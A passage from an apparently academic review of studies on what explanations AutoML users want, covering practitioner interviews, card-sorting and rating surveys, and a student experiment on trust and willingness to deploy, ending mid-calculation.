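Paterakis and colleagues' catalogue of questions is untested, but interviews provide some of the missing evidence because practitioners can describe what they wanted to know about a model and how they planned to use the answer. Four interview studies published between 2019 and 2023 cover 84 people. The interviewees' reasons for wanting an explanation range from finding an error in a table to persuading a sceptical executive, and an explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

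### The people interviewed

*Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (Wang, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with data scientists at IBM, most of whom had never used AutoML. Their views were mixed, and one said, "I hate it, but it is the future." They expected AutoML to save time and give them a first result to improve on, but worried that untrained people would use it to deploy poor models.

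In *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed only people who had used AutoML in their jobs, all of whom combined it with manual work. They rated their tools highest for ease of use and lowest for transparency. In *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) asked analysts and managers how their organisations used AutoML or planned to use it, and found a conflict between the speed of automation and the need for people to check the results. In *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) studied how users get around the limits of their tools. Their interviewees complained mainly of too little control and transparency, and of risks to private data.

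| Study | Interviewees | Experience with AutoML | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 data scientists at IBM, more than half of them in healthcare | 5 had tried it once or twice; all saw a demonstration | A demonstration with a progress panel, a pipeline diagram and a leaderboard |
| Xin and colleagues | 16 users, October 2019 to March 2020 | All had used it at work | 5 used cloud services, 4 commercial platforms, 5 open-source tools, 2 in-house tools |
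| Crisan and Fiore-Gartland | 17 analysts and 12 managers | 8 used it, 10 were experimenting, 11 neither used it nor planned to | Included DataRobot, H2O and Amazon SageMaker |
| Sun and colleagues | 19 users, May to July 2022 | All had used it at work | 10 used in-house systems, 8 commercial ones, 1 both |

Interviews can reveal reasons that researchers had not thought of, and the circumstances behind them, but they can't show how common those reasons are. The samples in these studies are small, the researchers recruited many interviewees through personal contacts, and the conversations did not all cover the same topics. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland acknowledge that some of their findings are based on a few observations. Estimating how many people need a given piece of information requires surveys and ranking studies.

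Interviews also can't show whether an explanation would have helped the person who asked for it, or whether they would even have used it. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), a study of AI practitioners in general, found that tools for explaining a trained model were among the most in demand, yet practitioners seldom used existing methods. The researchers suggest that the methods may not suit practitioners' problems, or that practitioners may not know about them.

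### Finding mistakes in the data and the pipeline

An AutoML system changes the data before it fits a model, and one healthcare data scientist at IBM wanted to see those changes first. If the system flagged data as unclean or cleaned it in a certain way, this interviewee wanted to know why, and would not trust a tool that just took in a table and returned a result. A colleague said such a system could miss how records relate to each other. In insurance claims, one emergency room visit can appear as a series of procedure codes, and someone has to know which codes belong together. If the system failed to group them, an analyst could not learn this from a feature ranking that lists each code separately.

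Leakage is another reason to look at the data. A data scientist at a travel company told Xin and colleagues that their tool detected a leak only when a column had a correlation of about 99.99 per cent with the outcome. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 customers in the churn table left, that 1,800 of those have a date under "final bill sent", and that nobody who stayed has one. Having a date then has a correlation of about 0.94 with leaving, so the tool would not detect the leak, although this column alone would classify 98 per cent of customers correctly. The data scientist dealt with the problem by structuring the data by hand before loading it.

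Another of their interviewees needed an explanation to debug a model for identifying objects in videos. The tool reported an accuracy of 94 per cent, but the exported model was far less accurate. The team took a couple of hours to work out how the tool had structured the model, and the interviewee eventually abandoned AutoML and went back to building models by hand. Process information about how the tool had prepared the data and calculated the score would have been more useful than a ranking of the model's features, which would probably not have solved the problem.

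Some users did not even get an explanation when the software failed. One of the five IBM data scientists who had tried AutoML uploaded a dataset to a prototype and specified binary classification, then got an error message that gave no reason and could not continue.

### Answering for a model

Before a company puts a model into use, someone usually has to approve it. A researcher who used AutoML to detect brand logos gave the tool top marks for visibility because it could log every run and display the structure of every network. But the researcher had "no idea what it's doing" and was unwilling to approve such a model for production. In Drozdal and colleagues' terms, the tool was transparent but not understandable. Xin and colleagues conclude that for important projects, people need to work on a model themselves before they understand it well enough to trust it. This case involved neural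 networks with unconventional structures, so a reviewer might find it easier to approve a random forest fitted to a table of customer data.

Some interviewees doubted that an explanation could ever be enough. A data scientist at another travel company told Sun and colleagues that AutoML could do simple, repetitive work but that people should keep making the decisions, because "these tools cannot take responsibility". An explanation can help a person decide whether to accept responsibility for a model, but it doesn't determine who should be responsible.

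Practitioners need records for regulators. A financial analyst told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that regulators often impose strict controls on critical models, and that anyone who has no clue what a model's result means is on "pretty thin ice". Other interviewees were concerned about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because it may require companies to explain automated decisions. An AutoML platform met part of this need for one user in Xin and colleagues' study by writing the documentation for legal compliance, which saved a lot of manual work.

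The legal background has changed since those interviews. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) proposes criteria for AutoML in human resources, including a check that the software states when it makes automated decisions about model selection. The paper links this check to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which covers what deployers must be told about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. A document written to meet such requirements may satisfy an auditor but be of little use to the engineer whose exported model doesn't work.

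### Persuading managers and clients

Data scientists often have to convince people who will never open the AutoML tool. One IBM interviewee had met vice-presidents at other companies who did not trust machine learning at all. A colleague addressed this by presenting real cases, such as a 25-year-old customer who has gone running in the same park every month for five years and therefore buys more shoes. The interviewee said audiences then accept the model at once.

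Such a story is a local explanation, and it would be just as convincing if the model were poor. The presenter chooses the customer, and a model that is wrong about thousands of others can still be right about this one. The story could therefore raise an audience's trust without making that trust better calibrated.

The need to persuade also affects which model people choose. An IBM consultant said that random forests usually predict far better than logistic regression, but that a client can see each feature's importance in a logistic regression's coefficients. Short projects and limited data pushed consultants further towards simple models. A data scientist in healthcare would implement a published model even if a new one did better, because hospitals preferred the published one. In these cases, explaining the most accurate model would come too late, because the client's preference had already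 ruled it out.

Clients and data scientists want different amounts of detail. A software engineer in finance told Sun and colleagues that her team used the tool's built-in charts internally but drew new ones for clients, because the automatic charts were ugly, uninformative and hard to understand. Another interviewee, at a startup, warned that clients become more confused when they hear why a particular feature has a value of 0.7. This person also kept explanations short to stop others from copying the company's ideas. *Position* (2024), which calls for a human-centred approach to AutoML, similarly distinguishes domain experts, who may care most about understanding the model, from machine-learning practitioners, who also want to know why the system returned it.

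Practitioners can persuade people to trust a model without explaining how it works. A biomedical researcher had to convince collaborators to trust a model that AutoML had found for predicting how patients respond to drugs. She also built the standard models and showed that the AutoML model performed better. This is evidence about the selection, because it compares the chosen model with alternatives the collaborators already knew.

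A convincing presentation may not be enough to get a model used. A healthcare manager told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that colleagues approved a model but never used it in marketing. The manager blamed disbelief in predictive models or a lack of funding. A better explanation might help only with the disbelief.

### Learning and deciding what to try next

Some people want an explanation so they can build a better model themselves next time. One IBM data scientist hoped AutoML would supply the code for each model as an example to practise with. Another wanted the system to cite research, such as a paper showing that a certain kind of neural network suits data with a certain distribution.

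Most of the people who wanted to learn from automatic model selection tools had never used one, but Xin and colleagues found that users do learn from them in practice. Users who could inspect the search history learned new modelling techniques and how much computing power different models need, although they had usually opened the history to check a result.

One newcomer to machine learning gained a few percentage points of performance from AutoML, but the project took longer than it would have without it. The user was curious about the many unfamiliar types of model in the tool and spent long periods exploring them.

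Information about the search also helps users decide whether to continue it. A machine-learning researcher in retail praised a platform that showed the progress of each run and compared the runs in a table. The platform helped the researcher cut hyperparameter values not worth searching. Two of Xin and colleagues' interviewees wanted a progress bar showing how long the search would take.

Practitioners sometimes change the search after seeing the pipeline it produced. The biomedical researcher once received a very complicated pipeline for a regression problem. She restricted the search to the elastic net, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, and got a better model. Accuracy alone would not have shown her that the first pipeline was needlessly complicated.

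### What people do when an explanation is missing

The most thorough workaround is to build the model again by hand. Six of Xin and colleagues' 16 interviewees switched to manual development for critical projects because they had to justify the model's structure, hyperparameters and individual decisions. This gives up most of the time AutoML was supposed to save. An IBM data scientist described an approach that took less work. AutoML had beaten the team's existing model on a problem they had already solved, so they rewrote their model following AutoML's recommendation. The interviewee was thrilled with the result but never used AutoML again, and wondered aloud whether it felt like cheating.

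Other users leave AutoML out of the final product and use its score as a baseline. An engineer at a social network ran it to see what performance to expect on a new task, then tried to beat that score by hand. An engineer using AutoML this way hardly needs to know how the winning pipeline works. A data leak would still matter, because it would raise the baseline beyond what any model could reach without the leak.

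The software engineer in finance checked new credit scores against those from a well-trained earlier model. If the two sets differed a lot, her team suspected a problem. This comparison is quick and catches gross errors, but it misses mistakes that both models make and casts suspicion on a new model that corrects the old one's mistakes.

Missing performance measures are easier to replace. A data scientist in healthcare had used a tool that reported only precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct. If a churn model flags ten of the 2,000 test customers and all ten leave, its precision is 100 per cent. But if 400 customers left in total, the model missed 390 of them and found only 2.5 per cent. Anyone who can export the predictions can calculate this share.

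Two of Sun and colleagues' interviewees said that automating machine learning turns one black box into a "double black-box". To look into the automated search, some users followed the learning curves, which show how performance on the training and validation data changes during training. Others sampled several searches and compared the models and scores. Learning curves can show that a model is memorising its training data, for example when training performance keeps improving while validation performance gets worse, but they don't show why the system chose that model over another.

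The data scientist at the travel company who had found the gap in leak detection also converted a finished model into if-else rules to make its predictions easier to follow and anticipate. If the company deploys these rules instead of the model, they need to predict well but no longer need to imitate the model closely.

Organisations can also control who uses the software. A retail manager told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that AutoML should be available only to data scientists who had shown they knew what they were doing. The researchers concluded that trust between colleagues was at least as important as trust in AutoML. When Xin and colleagues asked an interviewee whether a manual model or an equally accurate AutoML model deserved more confidence, the interviewee similarly said it depended on who had used the AutoML tool.

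Most of these workarounds require skill. Sun and colleagues observed that people with less machine learning experience relied more on what the platform offered and were less likely to work around its limits. A missing explanation is therefore a bigger problem for them than for an expert who can rebuild the model.

### Users who accept an opaque result

Not everyone wanted to see how AutoML worked. One IBM data scientist would decide whether to trust it "just" on the accuracy of its results. Another would trust a tested product and did not want to see the code, since the point of the tool was to save time.

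Several people who used AutoML at work took a similar view. The head of technology at a Kenyan healthcare organisation, interviewed by Sun and colleagues, used it for language processing in a chatbot and was satisfied with an accuracy of about 80 per cent. Another interviewee let the system deploy a new model automatically once its results passed a threshold. Automatic deployment is reasonable if the metric used for the threshold measures what matters and there is no data leakage.

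How much explanation a person wants can depend on the task. One engineer in the same study was content with any model that met the required standard, but objected to using AutoML in medicine, where nobody could hold it accountable for the rare cases it got wrong. Speed mattered most in early work. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland describe a manager who ran a default model for new clients and showed them the first trends, which were rough but good enough to get reactions that could guide the real analysis.

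Closed systems also have advantages. Xin and colleagues found that a search space users can't adjust makes models easier to compare and reproduce.

Interviewees had mixed views of charts. They told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that good visualisations of AutoML results were difficult and slow to make and often brought little benefit. One said, "Nobody wants to spend more hours in another tool." A manager said their industry was cutting out manual visualisation as much as possible, and an analyst in finance expected organisations to spend less time on charts as they grew. These findings are more credible because both researchers worked at Tableau, which sells visualisation software and would have had little reason to welcome them.

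The complaint was largely about the work of making charts, often in a separate program. A chart inside the AutoML tool could still be useful, and the researcher in retail found one helpful for narrowing the search. Other users prefer numbers. The engineer who objected to AutoML in medicine read the numbers directly and drew charts only for clients.

### How general the complaints are

*A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (Azevedo, Quaranta and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial check on the interviews from a broader collection of sources. It covers 54 academic publications and 108 practitioner sources from 2017 to 2022. "Multivocal" means that it includes blog posts and industry reports as well as academic research. Of the practitioner sources, 67 came from the advisory firm Gartner and 41 from a Google search. The researchers sorted the statements they found into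 18 benefits and 25 limitations, one of which is lack of transparency.

The review is not an independent test, because it cites Xin and colleagues on this point. But it also cites papers by people who ran into the problem while using AutoML for medical research. One reports that users could not see the structure or hyperparameters of their models. Another found that Google's AutoML Vision provided no logs or reports of its search, and warned that such tools' internal workings could change without users noticing. That risk is another reason to ask for explanations, and it hardly came up in the interviews. If a provider can change the search without telling anyone, a researcher who repeats a run and gets a different model can't tell whether the data or the software caused the difference.

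Given these papers, it is unlikely that the interviewers' questions prompted the complaint. The papers don't show what share of users have it, because Azevedo and colleagues selected only sources that emphasised benefits, challenges or limitations. Every source also had to cover a tool from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM, so the review over-represents large cloud providers. Xin and colleagues' interviewees rated cloud services 2.2 out of 5 for transparency on average, compared with 3.6 for open-source tools. These averages are rough because each group had only five users, but they suggest that the review may overstate the problem for people who run open-source software on their own machines.

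## Surveys and card-sorting studies of which information matters most

Interviews show why practitioners want a piece of information, but designers with limited screen space also need to know which information to put first. Researchers have studied this with card sorting and rating surveys. In card sorting, participants rank cards, each naming one piece of information, from most to least important. In a rating survey, they score each item separately on a scale.

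The results of two card sorts and one survey about AutoML, published between 2020 and 2023, seem to conflict. Participants who had to choose ranked some information about the search lowest, while those who could rate everything as important gave high scores to questions about how the system works and why it did what it did.

### Twenty students and 27 cards

Drozdal and colleagues asked 20 students to rank 27 pieces of information, each on a card, by how much they mattered for trusting an AutoML tool. Performance metrics and plots of performance came first. The list of model types the tool had considered came 20th, and how it had optimised the hyperparameters came last.

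The students did care about the process. They wanted to know what had happened to their data, but were much less interested in how the system had tuned its models. The card on data pre-processing came third, and the card on how the system created its pipelines came seventh.

The students ranked performance metrics first but ranked the card on how the system split the data into training and test sets 24th, near the bottom. This is odd because they need to know about the split to interpret the score. Luck inflates a winning score on the leaderboard but not one from an untouched test set.

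All 20 participants were using such a tool for the first time, and the ranking covers only their initial trust. None of them had to defend the model to a regulator or find out months later why it had stopped working. People in those situations might well rank the cards on the search and the data split higher.

### A more varied group and 24 cards

Zöller and colleagues ran a similar exercise with 36 people and 24 cards before they designed their XAutoML tool. Forty-four per cent of the participants called themselves data scientists, 31 per cent domain experts and 25 per cent AutoML researchers. A little over half worked in industry. Many had never heard of AutoML, so a researcher first showed each of them screenshots of a commercial system, from loading the data to checking the finished model's scores.

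Every card had a description and a sample picture, because most physicians don't know terms like "global surrogate". Participants ranked the cards by their importance for establishing trust in AutoML and its models, and could discard any they considered irrelevant. The researchers placed discarded cards last and gave each the average of the ranks they filled. For example, if someone discarded four cards, those cards filled ranks 21 to 24 and each counted as 22.5.

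Performance metrics ranked first by a wide margin, with an average rank of 4.5, followed by charts of those metrics at 8.6. Zöller and colleagues place explanations of the model's behaviour second in importance, after performance. The card for comparing the performance and explanations of several models averaged 10.0, local surrogates 10.7 and global surrogates 11.3. But explanations ranked only slightly ahead of process information. The card for viewing the complete pipeline also averaged 10.7, and the card on how the system chooses pipelines averaged 11.9.

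A rough calculation suggests that the average ranks in the middle of this list are hard to distinguish from chance. If all 36 people had shuffled their cards at random, each card would have had an expected average rank of 12.5, and about 19 in 20 averages would have fallen between 10.2 and 14.8. Eighteen of the 24 cards lie in that range. Only performance metrics, performance charts and the comparison of models rank clearly higher, and only the raw data, the pre-processed data and the comparison of hyperparameters between otherwise identical pipelines rank clearly lower.

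The participants did not rank the cards at random, though. An average rank near the middle can also come from groups that want opposite things. For example, domain experts gave the card on how the system chooses pipelines an average rank of 17.5, while AutoML researchers gave it 6.4.

### Where the roles disagreed

The three groups differed significantly on eight cards. The table gives the average rank in each group, where 1 is the most important and 24 the least.

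| Card | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the columns in the input data | 7.9 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Statistics of the input data | 10.3 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| The complete pipeline | 16.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| What the search space contains | 15.8 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| How the system chooses pipelines | 17.5 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| How the system chooses hyperparameters | 17.8 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
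| Hyperparameters of the model | 17.7 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Differences between pipelines | 17.5 | 10.8 | 10.9 |

For the input statistics, the search space and the model's hyperparameters, only one pair of groups in the table had a statistically significant difference.

Data scientists ranked the complete pipeline third among 24 cards and the way the system chooses pipelines sixth. Domain experts ranked both in the bottom third. This fits the distinction *Position* draws between domain experts and machine-learning practitioners. AutoML researchers went further and ranked the pipeline and how the system chooses it above performance metrics.

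None of the eight cards concerns performance or explanations of the model's behaviour, so a designer who has to serve all three groups with one screen can start with those two topics. The groups may still differ somewhat on them, since a sample of 36 would reveal only large differences.

A low rank can mean that people already have the information or that they can't use it. Data scientists said they always explore the data before building a model and don't need an AutoML interface to show it again. Domain experts said they lacked the background to interpret algorithm names, so the names wouldn't help them.

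Domain experts ranked the meaning of the columns second, and data scientists ranked it 20th. This difference matters because, in the churn example, this information exposes the leaked "final bill sent" column. A data scientist who has explored the table carefully may already have found the leak. One who skipped that step to save time would get no help from an interface built around the data scientists' ranking, whereas the head of customer service would probably notice the problem at a glance.

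Participants could also write their own cards, and they added seven. Five people wanted to change a candidate's settings or structure directly and see the effect. Another wanted to compare the model with an existing analytical model, and another wanted to compare the data at different steps of the pipeline to check that it still contained the relevant information.

### Knowledge in place of job titles

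On the other 16 cards, Zöller and colleagues found no clear relation between a person's role and what they wanted to see. They attribute the differences to background knowledge, so they propose describing users by expertise instead of role. Domain expertise lets a person judge whether predictions make sense. Machine-learning expertise helps them improve a model and check its behaviour, and AutoML expertise helps them refine and debug the search.

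By this measure, 19 of the 36 participants had domain expertise, 27 had machine-learning expertise and 10 had AutoML expertise. A physician who writes code would count in two groups. Having or lacking each kind of expertise gives eight possible combinations, with no sharp lines between them. The team recommends a single interface that offers something for every kind of knowledge and lets users open the parts they want, rather than eight separate interfaces.

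The proposal is sensible, but the card sort is weak evidence for it. Zöller and colleagues publish average ranks for domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers, but not for combinations of expertise, so readers can't check whether expertise predicts people's choices better than job titles do. Everyone in the sample was also proficient in at least one of the three areas, so the study leaves out people who know neither the subject nor machine learning, who might be the most tempted by a no-code tool.

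### Five questions about every stage

For *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021), Wang, Liao and colleagues collected ratings through a questionnaire, which they posted in May 2020 in data science chat channels at a multinational IT company. Of the 239 people who responded, 217 qualified because they had worked on a data science project. Only 75 of these completed the survey, which took up to half an hour, but the results include partial answers.

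The questionnaire divided a project into ten stages, from gathering requirements to making decisions with the finished model. For each stage they had worked on, respondents imagined that a system had automated it and rated how important it would be to get answers to five types of question. The types came from earlier research on software that adapts to its users' situation. The right-hand column applies them to the churn project.

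| Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | What can the system do automatically at this stage? | Can it create new features, or only fill gaps in the table? |
| How | How does the system do it? | How does it decide which candidate to train next? |
| Why | Why did the system act this way and give this output? | Why did it select the boosted trees over the random forest? |
| What-if | Would the system act differently if something changed? | Would it select the same model without the support-call column? |
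| Confidence | How confident is the system about this choice? | How sure is it that the boosted trees are better? |

Respondents used a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important", and Wang and colleagues report the most frequent answer for each stage. Confidence ranked highest, with "extremely important" the most frequent answer in most stages. "How" and "why" followed, at "very important" to "extremely important" in almost all stages. The most frequent answer was also "extremely important" for "what" in model building and deployment, and for "what-if" in feature engineering and in refining a model after deployment. No type had a most frequent answer below "moderately important" at any stage.

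The priority respondents gave to confidence is directly relevant when candidate models nearly tie. The question is how sure the system is about its choice. In the churn example, the answer should be "not very", because the boosted trees barely beat the random forest. But an interface could easily use the same label for something else, such as the model's predicted probability that one customer will leave, which can be 95 per cent even when the two models were nearly tied. The survey does not show which kind of confidence respondents had in mind.

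Expert data scientists had the strongest need for explanations, and "extremely important" was their most frequent answer at every stage. Managers also rated explanations highly for the technical stages. Citizen data scientists had the weakest need, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because citizen data scientists' projects are less often tied to critical business results.

Another possible reason for the low ratings from citizen data scientists is that people who have never traced a fault through a pipeline may not know which questions would have helped. Sun and colleagues observed that less experienced users are also less likely to work around a tool's limits, so these users may need explanations more than they want them.

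### How much automation people wanted

The same respondents said how much automation they had at each stage and how much they would like. Wang and colleagues defined five levels of automation, modelled partly on those for self-driving cars. The shares are averages across the ten stages.

| Level | Who decides | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | A person does the task | 22% together with level 1 |
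| 1: human-directed | A person selects the method and settings, and the system runs them | |
| 2: system-suggested, human-directed | The system proposes a configuration, and a person approves or changes it before the run | 42% |
| 3: system-directed | The system runs and reports progress, and a person can step in at any time | 22% |
| 4: full automation | The system decides everything, with no person involved | 14% |

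Most respondents did their current work at level 0 and wanted considerably more automation, but few wanted full automation for everything. Full automation was most popular for deploying a model, but even there it was not the top choice. Respondents in every role wanted people to keep doing most of the requirements gathering.

Domain experts and people in supporting roles, such as designers and salespeople, generally preferred levels 3 and 4. Expert and citizen data scientists mostly preferred levels 2 and 3. The engineers who prepare data and deploy models were more cautious still, and deployment was the only step most of them preferred to automate fully.

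The preferred level affects when the analyst needs an explanation. At level 2, the analyst must approve a configuration before the system trains anything, so a reason for the proposal is useful then, and a feature ranking of the finished model comes too late. At level 3, the analyst mainly needs to notice when to interrupt. Most AutoML tools give the analyst a finished leaderboard, which suits neither situation well.

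Respondents wanted the most explanation, and also the most automation, for feature engineering and deployment. Wang and colleagues infer that the need for explanations may grow as systems take over more of the work. This is still a guess, because there were only ten stages to compare and no test varied the level of automation while keeping everything else the same.

### Why process information ranks low and rates high

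The most obvious explanation for the clash is the format of the question. Survey respondents can rate one item highly without rating another lower. Suppose an analyst considers performance metrics and data preparation extremely important and hyperparameter tuning very important. The analyst could honestly give tuning four out of five in a survey and place it last in a card sort of these three items, without contradiction.

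Research on social values partly tests this explanation. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) compared rankings and ratings of desirable qualities in data from a large American survey. The two formats put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but differed in how individuals' preferences related to one another. If the same holds for AutoML, ratings would make hyperparameter tuning look more important in absolute terms but would probably not move it from the bottom of the order to the top.

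A ranking forces people to separate items that they consider equally important, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than a rating. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) presents evidence that ratings are the more valid measure. Designers can use rankings to help decide what belongs on the first screen, and ratings to help decide what should be available somewhere in the tool.

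The choice of participants also affected how some process cards ranked, but not others. Drozdal and colleagues studied students, while Zöller and colleagues used the same format with a group that included working data scientists. Out of 24 cards, the data scientists ranked the complete pipeline third and how the system chooses pipelines sixth, so experience seems to go with more interest in how pipelines are chosen. They still ranked how the system chooses hyperparameters 18th. Only the AutoML researchers ranked that card near the top, in fourth place. The comparison between the studies is loose because the two teams wrote different cards.

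The biggest problem is that "how" covered much more in the survey than in the card sorts. Respondents rated it for every stage they had worked on, and a "how" question about cleaning data resembles the pre-processing card that the students put third. The model-building stage had six sub-tasks, including splitting the data, selecting an algorithm, tuning it and combining models into an ensemble. Respondents rated each sub-task, and the researchers used each person's most frequent rating for the whole stage. Someone who rated "how" at five for four sub-tasks and at two for tuning and data splitting would count as a five. The published results can therefore show "how" as very important for model building even if many respondents cared little about tuning.

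Reporting only the most frequent answer hides a second kind of disagreement. If 30 of 100 respondents chose "extremely important", 25 "very", 25 "moderately", 10 "slightly" and 10 "not at all", the published answer would be "extremely important", although 70 people chose something lower.

The order of priorities can't be compared across the studies either. Survey respondents never rated performance metrics or column descriptions against the five questions, and none of Zöller and colleagues' 24 cards covered the system's confidence in its choice, which was the survey's top item. The closest card, for comparing several models, came third overall.

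The studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Participants were strongly interested in data preparation and in how the system arrives at a pipeline, but interest in the details of tuning was weak except among specialists. How strong the interest in the process is in absolute terms remains uncertain. Neither the card-sorting teams nor Wang and colleagues asked the same people to both rank and rate the same items, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the sample.

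### Newer surveys

Surveys since 2021 have covered either one part of the process or a different group of people. In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) studied why practitioners often tune by hand or use grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list, even though Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer trials. They interviewed 20 people and then surveyed 71, of whom 31 finished the questionnaire. The version published in 2025 had 49 survey respondents, according to the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *New Article "Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods"*.

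In the survey, participants marked which methods they used for which goals and rated how strongly each of 14 circumstances had influenced their choice. Hasebrook and colleagues identified six goals, including improving performance, understanding the model better, and meeting the expectations of the people who will see the work. The circumstances included the available computing power and how easily a person can trace what the method did.

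These results suggest another possible reason why hyperparameter optimisation ranked last. Some practitioners may care about following the search but prefer a method they already understand to an explanation of one they don't. A person who uses grid search, for example, can list in advance every setting the search will try, and hardly needs an explanation of how it picks candidates. A card sort can't detect this preference because it offers only explanations, not a choice of methods.

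Two recent surveys of executives show strong support for explanations. Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (2025) reports a Harris Poll of more than 800 senior data executives in eight countries. Four in five said an accurate AI decision that nobody can explain is more dangerous than a wrong one that people can trace. Their answer at least weighs accuracy against explanation, but it is an opinion about danger in general and did not commit them to giving up an accurate model. Dataiku, which sells a data science platform with AutoML functions, commissioned the poll.

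*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) draws on a survey of 370 executives who help decide how their organisations govern AI. In the survey, 76.1 per cent rated audit trails of an AI agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2 per cent gave that rating to safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. As with the ratings of 2020, the result is weakened because respondents could support both without having to choose. The survey also concerns agents in general, and an executive who wants an audit trail for accountability may never read one. Data scientists who have to check a pipeline that an agent wrote could have quite different priorities.

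### When preferred information doesn't help

Even a perfect measure of which information people prefer would not show whether that information improves their decisions. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) provides direct evidence, from outside AutoML, that people may not perform best with the explanations they prefer. Its participants used explanations in the form of decision trees, written language or maps of important features, which differed both in how much people liked them and in how well people performed with them.

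In a second study, the researchers compared ways of choosing an explanation for each person. Considering both preference and performance led to significantly better results than giving people the type of explanation they liked most. An assistant that considered only performance also received very positive ratings for how well it adapted to its users. People seem to have judged the explanations by whether they got the task right, which they could not know when they first stated a preference.

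Another limitation of the card sorts is that both teams had participants rank information by its importance for trust, and Wang and colleagues asked what people would need to evaluate and trust the system. Information that makes people comfortable with a model can differ from information that gives them a reason to reject it. For example, a high accuracy figure makes the leaky churn model look better, while a description of its columns could reveal the fault. Data scientists ranked the accuracy figure first and the description 20th, but they had no particular model in front of them, and nobody had told them that a column might be wrong.

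## Experiments on added information, trust and willingness to deploy

The 20 students who sorted cards for Drozdal and colleagues also reviewed an actual AutoML run, with and without one extra piece of information. With that information, their trust rose by almost a point on a five-point scale, and the number willing to deploy a pipeline went from 3 to 16. That is a large effect, but the experiment can't show whether their decisions improved. Experiments outside AutoML, mostly with lay participants, have measured decisions and found that explanations helped much less.

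### The pilot study

The experiment grew out of the four-student pilot study. Each student spent 30 minutes with each tool, thinking aloud while building models from a practice dataset about Titanic passengers. Meanwhile, the researchers asked how particular charts affected the students' trust.

Each of the four students preferred a different tool. Two kept returning to the data and complained that the tools did little to help them explore it. Another wanted to know which candidates the tools had considered. One student called feature engineering "complicated and important" but said, "I don't know how it's doing it".

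In response, Drozdal and colleagues chose to add a diagram of the feature engineering and charts showing how the values in each column are distributed. Most AutoML tools had neither at the time.

### Twenty students and two packets

The students in the main experiment, 15 graduate students and 5 undergraduates, all knew some machine learning. Each reviewed two packets of screenshots from IBM's AutoAI, with the company's name removed. The AutoAI run in the screenshots had produced four pipelines for deciding on loan applications.

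The basic packet contained the raw data, a picture of how the system created the pipelines, several performance measures and a ranking of the features. For half the students, the second packet added the distribution charts, with written notes on how to read them. For the other half, it added the feature-engineering diagram, which showed each transformation the system had tried and the resulting accuracy. Half the students saw the basic packet first.

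After each packet, the students rated four statements about trust, such as "I can depend on the tool", and nine about understanding. They also said whether they trusted any of the four pipelines enough to deploy it.

| | Basic packet | Packet with an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Understanding (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy a pipeline | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Chance does not plausibly explain the increase in willingness to deploy, because at least 13 of the 20 students must have changed their answer from no to yes. It is less clear which addition worked better. Average trust was 3.9 with the charts and 4.2 with the diagram, and 7 of 10 students would deploy a pipeline with the charts, compared with 9 of 10 with the diagram. Neither difference was significant, but groups of ten can reveal only very large differences. With 9 students willing to deploy in the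 diagram group, the difference would have been significant only if 3 or fewer had been willing in the chart group.

The diagram's success is surprising given the card sort the same students did in the same session. They ranked the card on how the system engineers features 25th out of 27, and the two cards on data distributions fifth and sixth. Information that people rank near the bottom can apparently still raise their trust a great deal.

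### Why the result concerns trust and not calibration

Both packets described the same four pipelines. The number of students who answered correctly rose from 3 to 16 if at least one pipeline was fit for use, but fell from 17 to 4 if none was. Drozdal and colleagues didn't vary whether the pipelines were fit for use, so their data can't show which is true. The students also answered for the four pipelines together, so nobody can check whether they would have picked the best one.

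Each student saw both versions, so they could easily spot the addition and guess what result the researchers hoped for. A third version with an equally elaborate but uninformative diagram would have shown how much of the increase came from the added information.

The students also read screenshots instead of using a live system, and their answers had no consequences for any borrower. A data scientist who doubts a column can normally inspect the table, or remove the column and retrain the model, but the students could do neither. The deployment question also asked about trust directly, so its correlation of 0.67 with the trust ratings is not independent evidence about behaviour. One student pointed out that a person can refuse to deploy an inaccurate model and still trust the tool that made it.

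### When more deployments mean better decisions

The shares in this experiment, 15 and 80 per cent, show how much the missing information matters. In a hypothetical set of 100 reviews, 50 are of sound models and 50 are of flawed ones. With the basic packet, reviewers might deploy 15 models, 10 sound and 5 flawed. They would then make 55 correct decisions, deploying 10 sound models and rejecting 45 flawed ones.

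With the added information they deploy 80. The table shows two ways in which those 80 could divide.

| | Basic packet | Addition, 50 sound and 30 flawed | Addition, 40 sound and 40 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models deployed, of 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Flawed models deployed, of 50 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 55 | 70 | 50 |
| Under-reliance rate | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Over-reliance rate | 10% | 60% | 80% |

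The under-reliance rate is the share of sound models that people reject, and the over-reliance rate is the share of flawed models that they deploy. A study needs both kinds of model to calculate both rates.

If $S$ of the 80 deployed models are sound, the number of correct decisions is

$$S + \bigl(50 - (80 - S)\bigr) = 2S - 30$$

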